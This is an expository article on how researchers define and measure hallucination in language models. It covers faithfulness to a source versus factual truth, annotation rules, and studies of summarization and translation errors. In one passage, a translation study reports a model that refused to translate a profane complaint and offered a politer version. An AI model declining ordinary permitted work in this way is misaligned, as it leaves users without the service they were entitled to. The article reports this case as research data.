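# What Counts as a Hallucination in a Language Model: The Standard Definition and Its Limits

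## Origin and wording of the standard definition

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers say that a model hallucinates when its output reads like ordinary text but contains material unsupported by the article, table or sentence it was working from. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition: "the generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Ji and colleagues call this "the most inclusive and standard" definition in their field, though they acknowledge that usage differs from task to task.

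### How a model writes with and without a source

A model's text comes out in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to those probabilities (a procedure known as sampling), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If x stands for whatever the user supplied and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is the product of the single steps:

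P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor in this product is the probability that the trained model assigns to a token, given the text before it. None of the factors measures whether the output is true or whether x supports it.

Many tasks come with a source, which is the material the output has to stick to, such as the article in summarization, the foreign sentence in translation, or the table when a program turns data into prose. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) shows the effect of a source using a short biography. When a model without any data about the person reaches the month of birth, it gives all twelve months roughly the same probability. A model with a table that lists the month puts its probability on that month. But the table can make predictions worse when the biography includes a fact the table lacks. Suppose the table lists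 a profession but no nationality, and the training biography begins "is a french writer". The model without the table gives a small probability to a nationality, because biographies often have one there. The model with the table puts its probability on the profession instead, so it does worse on the word "french".

Filippova used this difference to score each training sentence. The score is the share of words that the model with the source predicted wrongly and that the model without the source gave a higher probability. Filippova took such words to have no basis in the source, then tagged every training example with its score and generated text from the trained model using the tag for the lowest scores. Human raters judged 66 percent of its sentences faithful to the table, compared with 51 percent for the same model without tags. Much of the unsupported text therefore came from the model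 learning to imitate training sentences that went beyond their own tables.

### From image detail to unsupported text

The word "hallucination" had a favourable meaning in computing before it had an unfavourable one. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes a program for enlarging the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record. For each pixel of the enlarged picture, the program searched a collection of face photographs for the one that best matched the blurry input there, and copied its fine detail as a prediction. It then computed the picture that best fitted both the predictions and the input. It enlarged faces of 12 by 16 pixels, barely detectable as faces, to 96 by 128. Baker and Kanade wrote that the added pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated", and they were pleased that eyebrows and lips emerged "even though there is little evidence for them in the input". The method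 helped only when the photographs it drew on resembled the input, and it did worse than ordinary interpolation on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes.

Two years later, Baker and Kanade (2002) named the method a "hallucination or recogstruction algorithm" in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* and also applied it to printed text. Ji and colleagues credit Baker and Kanade with the first use of the term in computer vision, but Eric Mjolsness had already used it in his 1986 doctoral thesis.

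By 2018 the word also named an error. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) applied it to programs that mention objects missing from the photographs they describe. The captioning models that did this most tended to make errors driven by language priors, which are expectations about which words usually go together. Baker and Kanade's program did something similar with eyebrows, but a caption has to report what is in the picture, so a plausible addition makes the caption wrong. Rohrbach and colleagues also found that the models with the best scores on standard sentence metrics did not always hallucinate less.

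The word was applied to text by 2015, when the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote that a small language model had "hallucinated" a link in a citation. It became a technical term in machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it only for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which would exclude a translation with one wrong noun. They reported that a simple search was enough to find such hallucinations. Work on translation kept the definition narrow for some years. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) places hallucinations at the extreme end of translation system failures and deals with two prominent types, "detached" outputs, which have nothing to do with the input, and "oscillatory" outputs, which repeat the same words.

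Research on summaries lowered the threshold for hallucination to a single unsupported word. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and counted a summary as hallucinated if it had any span of words "not supported by the input document". In one of their examples, a summary renamed the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel", an error that would have been enough even if the rest of the summary were perfect. Maynez and colleagues considered invention a fault when the task comes with a source, but accepted it in open-ended writing, which "requires the model to hallucinate text" because a story has no source document.

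### The four works behind the definition

Ji and colleagues cite four works for their wording: one by Filippova, one by Maynez and colleagues, and two others from 2020, one on tables and one mainly on translation. All four treat hallucination as a failure to stick to the source, but not all of them treat nonsense as hallucination, which is easy to miss when they are cited together.

Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, built a collection of more than 120,000 examples, each pairing a Wikipedia table with a sentence that describes part of it. They describe hallucination as text that is "fluent but not faithful to the source". In preparing the data, annotators removed details that the table didn't support, whether or not they were true. For example, one original Wikipedia sentence mentioned that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had won a German under-23 title, and an annotator struck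 the title out because the table listed only her international competitions.

In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) explicitly follow Maynez and colleagues and count any span that the source does not support as a hallucination. If a translation contains "happily" and nothing in the Chinese sentence corresponds to it, that word is a hallucination. Annotators labelled each translation as faithful, incomprehensible, or containing hallucinations, and Zhou and colleagues removed the incomprehensible ones (15 from one translation model and 3 from the other) before building their test set. Annotators reached only moderate agreement on which words were hallucinated, and Zhou and colleagues suspected this was partly because ungrammatical translations were hard to tell from hallucinated ones.

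Maynez and colleagues separated incoherence from hallucination more fully. They told annotators to judge hallucination without regard to a summary's quality, and they had incoherence rated in a separate exercise, in which annotators saw the summary without the article. All three annotators agreed that some wording was incoherent in 9.5 to 20.3 percent of the machine-written summaries, depending on the system. These ratings barely correlated with the faithfulness ratings (0.067, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so at least in short news summaries, a sentence's coherence is a very poor guide to whether the article supports it.

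Of the four, only Fillippova gives both halves of the later definition. Fillippova noted that hallucinations had no formal definition, but that the term was "standardly used" for generated content "either unfaithful to the input, or nonsensical". The sentence credits this usage to Maynez and colleagues, whose paper does not contain the word "nonsensical". Fillippova then worked only on unfaithful text.

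So the half of the definition about nonsense has little precedent. Ji and colleagues most likely took the pairing from Filippova, who used nearly the same phrase in reverse order. They may also have been thinking of translation, where babbling output counted as hallucination. Their introduction cites *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* among the works that had found models producing nonsensical or unfaithful text. "Unfaithful to the source" would have been enough to summarize what the four cited works measured.

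### What the wording requires and what it leaves out

The definition joins two conditions with "or", so an output that meets either one counts as a hallucination. A reader can recognize nonsense from the output alone, but has to compare the output with the source to tell whether it is unfaithful.

Ji and colleagues give no test for the first condition, "nonsensical," in their section on definitions. They explain faithfulness as "staying consistent and truthful to the provided source" and call it an antonym of hallucination, which implies that a faithful text cannot be a hallucination. They then distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Both kinds are defined by their relation to a source. The "nonsensical" condition makes a difference only in odd cases, such as a summary that repeats one correct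 phrase until it stops making sense. In nearly all other cases the definition depends on faithfulness, which requires a provided source. A person who types only a question into a chatbot has not provided a source in the sense that an article is the source for a summary.

The definition does not require the output to be false, so a correct statement can count as a hallucination. For example, language models sometimes reproduce private details from their training text, such as a real person's telephone number. Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination because the number is not in the input, even though it is correct.

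The definition also doesn't mention confidence, so a flat assertion and a hedged guess both count as hallucinations if the source supports neither. Nor does it mention cause. Filippova traced hallucinations mainly to poor training data, and Ji and colleagues survey causes at length, but they keep causes out of the definition. And because the definition applies to "content", it doesn't depend on what a model intends, or whether it intends anything.

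Because of these omissions, an annotator can apply the definition with only two texts and no access to the model, which suited the tasks of 2020 very well. But the omissions also mean that outputs with quite different origins get the same name.

### The analogy with perception

Ji and colleagues justify the name by comparison with psychology. They quote the researcher Jan Dirk Blom, who defines a hallucination as a percept that a waking person has "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus from the extracorporeal world", and they paraphrase this as an unreal perception that feels real. In the comparison, the generated text corresponds to the percept and the source to the stimulus. Fluency makes hallucinated text seem to rest on a real context, as vividness makes a hallucinated voice seem to come from the room, and both are hard to tell from real ones at first glance.

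The comparison has some merit because Blom's definition, like that of Ji and colleagues, is based on a missing input and doesn't mention falsehood. The comparison fits best when the output has no counterpart in the source, as when captioning models described objects that weren't in the photographs.

The analogy with psychology fits other cases less well. When a summary garbles a fact from the article, the stimulus is present but misrepresented, which psychologists would sooner call an illusion. Nonsensical output has no obvious counterpart, since a hallucinated voice can make sense. A psychological hallucination seems real to the person who has it, whereas a model's fluent text seems well grounded to the reader. The analogy explains why the name caught on, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about what happens inside a model.

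### How chatbots widened the term

Even before ChatGPT, some developers had dropped the source from their descriptions of hallucination. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it described as "confident statements that are not true". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and newspapers soon used the word for anything the chatbot got wrong. By May 2023, OpenAI was describing hallucination as a tendency to invent facts when uncertain and also as "a model's logical mistakes", which would include arithmetic errors. The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense to its entry in 2023.

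*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers broadened the term from ungrounded translations to unsupported summaries, then to output that is simply "unfactual", and then to the actions of AI agents, which can now count as hallucinations if they do not fit the instructions or the state of the environment. Liu, Gangal and colleagues see the survey by Ji and colleagues as part of this broadening. The survey's definition still puts a provided source first, but its discussion of question answering and much later work stretch "source" to include general world knowledge.

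Two specialists can therefore disagree about a single sentence. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard definition, then adds that hallucinations have come to include "a vast array of failures of faithfulness and factuality". In everyday use, the word now covers almost any wrong answer from a chatbot, including many that a strict reading of the definition cannot classify because nobody supplied a source.

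## How an output is tested against its source

A reader can test an output against a supplied source in three steps. First, the reader splits the output into claims small enough to check individually. Second, the reader compares each claim with the source, which may entail the claim (if the source is true, the claim must be true), contradict it, or do neither. Third, the reader labels the whole output. Under the strict rule, one claim that the source does not entail makes it a hallucination.

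Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article about a company, TechCorp, whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply chain disruptions, and the shares dropped 8 percent. In a model's summary, TechCorp beat expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praised the company's strong performance. The article supports the revenue figure but contradicts the claim about expectations. Liu and colleagues also mark the praise as false because Smith was explaining a shortfall, though a stricter reader might call it merely unsupported, since an executive can do both. The summary might also have given 1998 as the year TechCorp was founded, a date the article neither supports nor contradicts. Under the strict rule, the claims about expectations, the praise and the founding date would each be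 enough to make the summary fail.

### The rule as a formula

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the strict rule like this:

y_faith(a, R) = **1**[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]

In this formula, a is the output under test, which in their study was an answer to a question, and R is the text to check it against. They used short reference answers from question datasets as R, but R can also be an article or a table. The expression claims(a) is the set of claims in the output, and c is any one of them. The sign ∃ means "there is at least one", the colon means "such that", and R ⊭ c means that R does not entail c. The bold 1 is an indicator function, which equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. So the formula gives 1, a hallucination, if the output contains at least one claim that R does not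 entail, and 0 if R entails them all.

"Entails" is looser here than in logic. For Valjakka and colleagues, R entails a claim if R provides sufficient evidence for that claim, and a contradiction is a direct conflict with the facts in R, not a formal negation. They also treat claims(a) as an idealization, so one can use the rule without writing out the list.

Under this formula, longer outputs fail more often, because each extra claim is another chance to fail. If each claim had a 98 percent chance of support, independently of the others, an output with one claim would pass 98 percent of the time, and one with twenty claims would pass only 67 percent of the time. So when one model writes longer outputs than another, the difference in their hallucination rates partly reflects length. Omissions never count against an output. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that an article always entails its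 own first sentence, so a system could score perfectly on such a test by copying that sentence. An output with no claims also passes automatically, since it contains nothing for R to support.

Liu and colleagues use a more lenient rule. They label each claim true, false or unknown, and count an output as a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. The founding date, taken alone, would be unknown under that rule, so the summary would pass. The standard definition is closer to the strict formula, because Ji and colleagues count claims that the source leaves open as hallucinations. But the difference can shrink in practice. In the TechCorp example, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the article is a complete account of the events, so an event missing from it presumably did not happen.

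Software can make the comparison too. An entailment classifier is a model trained on pairs of texts to judge whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Maynez and colleagues ran one on their summaries of BBC articles. Its scores had a moderate correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for the usual measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. But for the best system, the classifier judged that 41.8 percent of summaries matched their articles, whereas human annotators found only 26.9 percent faithful. This was probably partly because the classifier had been trained on pairs of single sentences and was now applied to whole articles. Ji and colleagues report that later researchers got better results by splitting the article into sentences first.

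### Contradictions and additions

Ji and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of hallucination with a passage about vaccines. According to the passage, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. The output "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021" contradicts the passage, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. The output "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" is an extrinsic hallucination, because the passage mentions trials but not the countries running them. In the notation above, with ¬ for "not", a claim is intrinsic if R ⊨ ¬c, and extrinsic if R ⊭ c and R ⊭ ¬c, in which case it may well be true.

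Ji and colleagues cite Maynez and colleagues for these categories, but Maynez and colleagues defined them by where the hallucinated material came from. A hallucination was intrinsic if the summary misused names or ideas from the article, and extrinsic if it brought in something from outside. One summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classed this as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor. They also note that the article does not settle whether Khan had ever been mayor, so the same words are extrinsic under the definition of Ji and colleagues. Maynez and colleagues classed "Nigel" Goldsmith as extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. But the article gives the man's name as Zac, so the error looks like a plain contradiction, which would make it intrinsic under the definition of Ji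 and colleagues.

In the machine-written summaries, all three annotators agreed on an intrinsic hallucination in 16.9 to 19.9 percent of cases, depending on the system, and on an extrinsic one in 63.3 to 71.5 percent. Some of the cases counted as extrinsic were wrong names like Nigel, so these figures don't show that additions to the article were three or four times as common as contradictions of it.

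The annotators in that study highlighted the spans of words that the article did not support, rather than listing claims. The average span was between six and eight and a half words long. Highlighting shows where an error is and is quicker than rewriting a summary as separate statements. But a summary is supposed to use its own words, so an annotator who highlighted every phrase missing from the article would highlight nearly everything. Maynez and colleagues therefore exempted paraphrases and "any information that can be inferred from the document". With that exemption, the span method and the claim method should usually give the same verdict.

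### Sources and tolerance in different tasks

The test is the same in every task, but the source is not. Ji and colleagues give examples of both kinds of hallucination for each task:

| Task | Source | Contradicts the source | Goes beyond the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | A passage about vaccines | The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2021 | China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials |
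| Data-to-text | A table of basketball results | Houston has lost four games (the table has five) | Houston has won six of its last seven games |
| Hotel booking dialogue | A record of a moderately priced hotel | The hotel is in a high price range | The hotel is in San Diego |
| Open conversation | Earlier remarks and a passage about tennis | The speaker's favourite player is "Roger Nadal" | Djokovic has been among the world's top ten |
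| Translation | A Chinese sentence: Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday | Jerry didn't go to the bookstore | Michael went happily, with his friend |

Tolerance for hallucination also varies by task. Ji and colleagues describe it as very low for summaries and for text generated from data, such as a patient's medical details. It is higher in conversation, because a chatbot that only repeated its input would be dull. They accept some invention in small talk as long as it involves no serious factual error. A tolerated invention is still a hallucination, but it matters less. The speaker's remark about liking Djokovic is a different problem, because it reports a preference, which no passage about tennis could support or contradict. An evaluator has to leave such remarks out of claims(a), or every reply that contains one will fail.

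When the conversation is used as a source, a chatbot can also hallucinate by contradicting itself. For example, it might give one name when a user asks "What is your name?" and another when the user asks "May I ask your name?" Ji and colleagues say that this can count as an intrinsic hallucination.

In translation, researchers disagree about where the threshold lies. "Jerry" for Michael is a hallucination in the table above, but *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) would not count it. The paper treats a wrong name as a failed attempt to translate part of the sentence, and keeps the word "hallucination" for translations detached from the source sentence. It also excludes translations that leave something out, which some earlier researchers had included. One reason for drawing the line there is that a program for estimating translation quality did well at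 finding ordinary errors in the paper's data, but found less than half as many hallucinations as simple measures of the translation model's own uncertainty. If detached translations need different detectors, a separate name for them is useful, even if it makes translation an exception to the general definition.

### What "nonsensical" adds

Language models sometimes produce outputs that make no claims, and these pass the faithfulness formula because they contain nothing to check against the source. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) reproduces one example, an Italian translation that just repeats "aspetta" ("wait"). The standard definition covers such outputs with the word "nonsensical".

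Ji and colleagues classify nonsense somewhat inconsistently. Before they introduce hallucination, they call repetitive loops and incoherent text "degeneration". Later, when they discuss how to sort hallucinated passages automatically, they count a passage as intrinsic if it is "wrong or nonsensical". That fits badly with their own definition of intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, since gibberish can hardly contradict a source.

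Translation researchers have studied this sort of output most closely. In an early experiment, Agarwal and colleagues took sentences that a German-to-English system translated acceptably, inserted one extra token in each, and ran them through the system again. They counted a hallucination if the new translation had almost no words in common with the old one. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of this research, the added token could produce hallucinations in 73 percent of sentences when the system always chose the most likely next token, and in 48 percent when it used beam search, which keeps several partial translations in play and picks the best at the end. The rate was about 15 percent for a small Transformer, a newer type of model whose design is behind today's language models. The test compared two translations with each other, so it measured how much a trivial change in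 the input altered the output, which is not quite the same as how far a translation strays from its source.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, a later paper by Microsoft researchers, tested whether memorized sentences are more likely to produce hallucinations when the input is slightly changed. The researchers trained ten models on different subsets of 160,000 German and English sentence pairs. They counted a pair as memorized if models that had trained on it translated it much better than models that had not. They then put each of 30 common tokens in front of the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 others chosen at random. Of the memorized sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, compared with one of the random sentences. The gap depended on how they measured memorization, and under the coarsest measure the counts were only 8 and 4.

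They also found that particular faults in the training data led to particular kinds of nonsense. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the data, arranged in several patterns. In one, the same 21 German sentences appeared a thousand times each, every time with a different, unrelated English sentence. The model trained on this data translated 16 of those 21 sentences into loops. In another, 21 English sentences appeared a thousand times each with unrelated German ones, and the model copied out an English sentence from its training data for 8 of 21 test sentences. The looping model scored as well on an ordinary test set as a model trained without the mismatched pairs, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would not have noticed the problem.

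### Judging nonsense without the source

Readers largely agree about which words make a text incoherent, even without the source. Maynez and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was between 0.84 and 0.98 for incoherence, and between 0.67 and 0.73 for hallucination, which annotators had to read the article to judge.

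Many detached translations, by contrast, make perfect sense. Guerreiro and colleagues took 3,415 German-to-English translations that automatic checks had flagged as possibly wrong and had professional translators examine them. The translators found 294 hallucinations. Of these, 86 were repetitive, and the other 208 were largely fluent English with little or no connection to the German. A sentence about moving into one's room, opening the windows and breathing deeply became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Someone who saw only the English would have no reason to doubt it. Even a strange translation can't always be recognized as wrong without the source. One of the detached translations in the Microsoft study includes the line "blood alone moves the wheel of history", which could be an accurate translation of a speech, but the German sentence was about carrying out checks more rigorously.

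Repetition is not a reliable sign of hallucination either. Among the most memorized pairs in the Microsoft study is the German "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which is correctly translated into English as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". To allow for such cases, the study's automatic check for loops counted the most repeated phrase in the translation and in the source, and flagged the translation only if its count was higher by at least two. So plain gibberish can be identified as nonsense without a source, but the source is still useful for judging loops, and fluent translations detached from their source are unfaithful rather than nonsensical.

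Even older translation systems rarely produced this kind of nonsense from clean text. Guerreiro and colleagues cited earlier estimates of 0.2 to 2 percent and expected their own system to be near the bottom of that range. Large language models fail in other ways. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) covered 100 translation directions and found, according to Vasileva and Sim, that when these models failed, they mostly translated into the wrong language, added material or did not translate at all.

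Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation company Language Weaver, sorted the additions they saw into four grades: repetition, such as the string of "aspetta"; translations wholly detached from the source; translations with a detached portion; and translations with only a couple of extra words. In a public collection of 4,901 translations from English into Chinese, Japanese and Russian, based on a 2024 competition, they labelled 54 cases, most of them refusals or explanations. One model, asked to translate a complaint full of swearing about a file that wouldn't open, apologized and offered to translate a politer version. The 54 cases are about 1 percent of the collection, but this is not a reliable rate because Vasileva and Sim looked for problems only among translations with very low quality scores, and small, fluent additions would often have scored too well to be included.

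Language models do much worse with languages that have little text to train on. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that hallucinations were common when models translated from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken mainly in Nigeria. Some outputs were entirely random, and others were on topic but unrelated to the source sentence. Many had religious themes, and some were racist or violent. For English, Chinese or German, current models seldom produce the babble that the nonsense clause seems to describe, but a Dinka speaker who needs medical information may still get it.

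### Hard cases

Even with the source available, evaluators disagree about some outputs, most often over what a reader can infer. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting the two. A journalist summarizes it with the words "President Obama". Nearly every reader would make that inference, but Maynez and colleagues count the phrase as an intrinsic hallucination because the link comes from the journalist's knowledge and not from the article. Vasileva and Sim describe a similar case in which the Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea as the country. The writer may have meant North Korea, but the English sentence doesn't name a country, and a wrong guess could cause offence. They are less concerned about a translation that spells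 out an acronym, which a human translator might do to help the reader.

Evaluators can't exclude all background knowledge. Even in the Ebola example, 2021 contradicts 2019 only if the reader knows that a first approval can happen only once. But if evaluators may add everything an educated reader knows to the source, they can infer any well-known fact, and fewer outputs count as extrinsic hallucinations. A sensible compromise is to allow knowledge of what words mean and how the world generally works, but not knowledge of particular people and events. Under that rule, the Ebola claim is a contradiction and "President Obama" is unsupported. The second result is harsh on the journalist, but annotators could apply the rule consistently.

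In principle, the formula gives a sentence the same label whether an evaluator keeps it whole or splits it, because a source supports "A and B" exactly when it supports both A and B. Splitting does change the counts. "TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion" is one wrong claim out of one if left whole, and one out of two if split. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the choice of unit changed which of two systems looked better. An older system that copied words from the article had slightly fewer extrinsic spans than a newer one (1,424 against 1,520), but its spans were longer, so it had many more extrinsic words (12,075 against 9,302).

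An evaluator can also split an output too finely. Suppose a summary of the TechCorp article states that the shares fell because of supply chain disruptions. If the evaluator splits this into "the shares fell" and "there were supply chain disruptions", the article supports both. But Smith blamed the disruptions for the revenue, not the share price, so the evaluator misses the unsupported claim that the disruptions caused the fall in shares. Vasileva and Sim had the opposite problem when they tried to detect additions in translations automatically. Their program searched for consecutive translated words with no counterpart in the source. When they set it to ignore runs shorter than two or three words, it missed one-word additions, but a lower setting risked too many false alarms.

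Hedged claims are also hard to test. Liu and colleagues treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and would leave the second outside their definition unless it came with something testable, such as a probability of 70 percent. The comparison is easier when the source itself contains a hedge. The vaccine passage calls a COVID-19 vaccine "unlikely" to be ready this year, so a summary that says no vaccine will be ready goes further than its source. Hedges that the model adds are harder to judge. If "may" means only that the passage leaves the matter open, "China may have started clinical trials" is hard to fault, and a model could pass the test by adding "may" to every claim. But readers usually take "may" as a sign that the writer has some reason to believe the claim, and the passage gives none. An evaluator who wants to discourage guessing should probably count the sentence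 as unsupported.

Ji and colleagues count private details that models recite from their training text as hallucinations, even when the details are accurate, because they are missing from the input. That reason works well for the translation model that copied out sentences from its training data, because it had a German sentence to translate and ignored it. It is less convincing for a recited phone number, which harms its owner only because it is correct. If the prompt counts as the source, the number is unsupported, but so is "Paris" as an answer to a question about the capital of France. If the prompt doesn't count as a source, the test has nothing to compare the number with.

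## How faithfulness to a source differs from truth

The standard definition concerns faithfulness to a source, whereas factuality is agreement with the world, whatever the source contains. Ji and colleagues distinguish the two but note that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the terms equivalent. Anyone who reads a "factuality score" in a summarization paper therefore has to check whether it measures agreement with the source or with the world.

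### The four combinations

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, imagine a supplied text that dates the founding of Google to 2001. The real year is 1998. A model that answers "1998" gives a true answer that is unfaithful to the text, and a model that answers "2001" gives a faithful answer that is false. If the same text correctly names Larry Page and Sergey Brin as the founders, it can supply an example of every combination:

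| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the text | Page and Brin founded Google | Google dates from 2001 |
| Unfaithful to the text | Google dates from 1998 | Google dates from 2005 |

Under the standard definition, both claims in the bottom row are hallucinations and neither claim in the top row is. So a model can repeat a mistake from its source without hallucinating, and it can hallucinate by correcting that mistake.

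Hajji and colleagues accept this result and hold that a model must keep to the supplied text even where the text conflicts with the facts. They also criticize the usual distinction between faithfulness and factuality because, they say, it treats every correct answer as faithful. This criticism seems inconsistent with how other researchers use the distinction. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of hallucinations in summaries, gives an example much like the Google one. If a passage states that water has a smell, the claim that water is odourless is a hallucination, although it is true.

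A user who asks what year the text gives wants 2001, but one who asks when Google began, and pastes in the text to help, wants 1998. The most helpful reply to either user is probably that the text gives 2001 but the company was founded in 1998. That reply fails under the strict formula because the text contradicts its second half.

Conflicts of this kind arise only when the source is wrong. If everything in the source is true, every claim it entails is true and every claim it contradicts is false, so a hallucination can be true only if it adds a claim that the source neither entails nor contradicts. Maynez and colleagues call information that is correct but missing from the source a "factual hallucination." The answer "1998" is one, but most examples in the research are additions to articles that nobody suspects of being wrong.

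### How often unsupported statements are true

In a 2020 study of models now long out of date, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 BBC articles at random and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from different models and one from the journalist who wrote the article. Three annotators judged each summary. Depending on the model, 73.1 to 79.3 percent of the machine-written summaries contained a hallucination that all three annotators marked, as did 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries. The journalist's summary is the sentence that introduces the article, and it often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

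In a second round, annotators judged whether each of the 1,869 machine-written summaries with a marked hallucination was true as a whole. They could consult the article, Wikipedia and Google. A summary counted as factual only if all three annotators called it true. The best model was the only one of the four pretrained on a large body of general text. Of its summaries, 26.9 percent were faithful and another 7.8 percent were unfaithful but true. For an older model that could copy words from the article, only 2.6 percent were unfaithful but true.

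Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Of the best model's summaries that contained either kind of hallucination, about 89 percent were wrong, so the conclusion is roughly right even for that model. They presumed the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, got a very different result from the same collection of BBC articles. They took 800 summaries by BART, a newer pretrained model, and picked out the 2,838 entities in them, such as people, places, dates and numbers. They then labelled each entity by hand:

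| Label | Entities | Share | Example from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% | "Edinburgh Zoo", in a story about its giant panda |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% | "Cardiff", for a park that the article names without its city |
| Unsupported and not factual | 421 | 14.8% | "Waverley", as the name of the cafe in the Sydney siege |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea", a victim's home town, as the site of a power station |

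Of the 862 entities that BART added from outside the article, 51 percent were factually correct. Maynez and colleagues had reported that less than 10 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were factually correct.

Part of the gap comes from differences between the models. Even among the four older ones, the pretrained model produced three times as many unfaithful but true summaries as the copying model, and BART was also pretrained.

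The result also depends on whether whole summaries or individual entities are judged. One of the summaries printed by Maynez and colleagues correctly places the London mayoral election in 2016, a date missing from the article, but calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin". The summary as a whole is false, but counting by entity gives one true addition and one false one. Checking only entities also misses many errors. A summary could say that the right candidate won an election that had not yet taken place, and every name in it could still be correct. The choice of unit can't explain everything, though. BART's summaries contained only about one unsupported entity each on average, so few of them had many additions that a single error could cause to be counted as false.

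The labelling rules differed as well. Cao and colleagues called an entity non-factual if they could find nothing online to prove or disprove it, so some of the 421 may be true. They also excluded the 55 misused entities. Maynez and colleagues counted misused material and required a unanimous verdict, so one doubtful annotator could prevent a summary from being labelled "factual". Both rules probably undercount true additions, and the unanimity rule seems to undercount them more. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither is a good estimate for a current model.

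Cao and colleagues also tried to tell true additions from false ones. They blanked out each entity in a summary and measured the probability that a model with access to the article assigned to the missing words. The average was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for entities that were unsupported and not factual. Their classifier combined this probability with the probability from a model that had not seen the article, much as Filippova had done for training sentences, and with a check on whether the entity appeared in the article. It was right about an entity's truth 91 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a program that treated every entity missing from the article as false.

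Many of the true additions seem to have come from the BBC articles used in training. A model trained on those articles gave these additions high probability, while one trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles often did not. Where the gap between the two models was widest, the added entity appeared an average of 2.2 times in the ten most similar BBC training articles, compared with 0.8 times in the ten most similar CNN and Daily Mail articles. BART could add "Cardiff" because it had learned from similar stories.

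Cao and colleagues then used the classifier to penalize false entities during training. The share of entities classed as factual rose from 82.8 to 90.1 percent, and the share classed as true additions rose from 21.4 to 24.0 percent. This suggests that a developer can reduce false additions without losing the true ones. But they measured both shares with the same classifier they had used in training, and it was least reliable on true additions. In a separate test, only 61 percent of the entities it labelled as true additions were labelled correctly.

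### Whether true additions are acceptable

Maynez and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had not agreed on whether a summary may add true information that is not in the source. They considered hallucinations "acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are also factual. People who summarize a text use their own words and draw on what they already know. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience may need background that the original readers did not. Cao and colleagues make the same argument using an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which helps readers who wouldn't otherwise know why his speech about asylum seekers matters.

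Both groups count these additions as hallucinations but argue that some hallucinations are welcome. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) goes further and reserves the term "genuine hallucination" for a claim that no credible source can verify. This reverses the verdicts in the Google example, because "2001" would now be a hallucination and "1998" would not.

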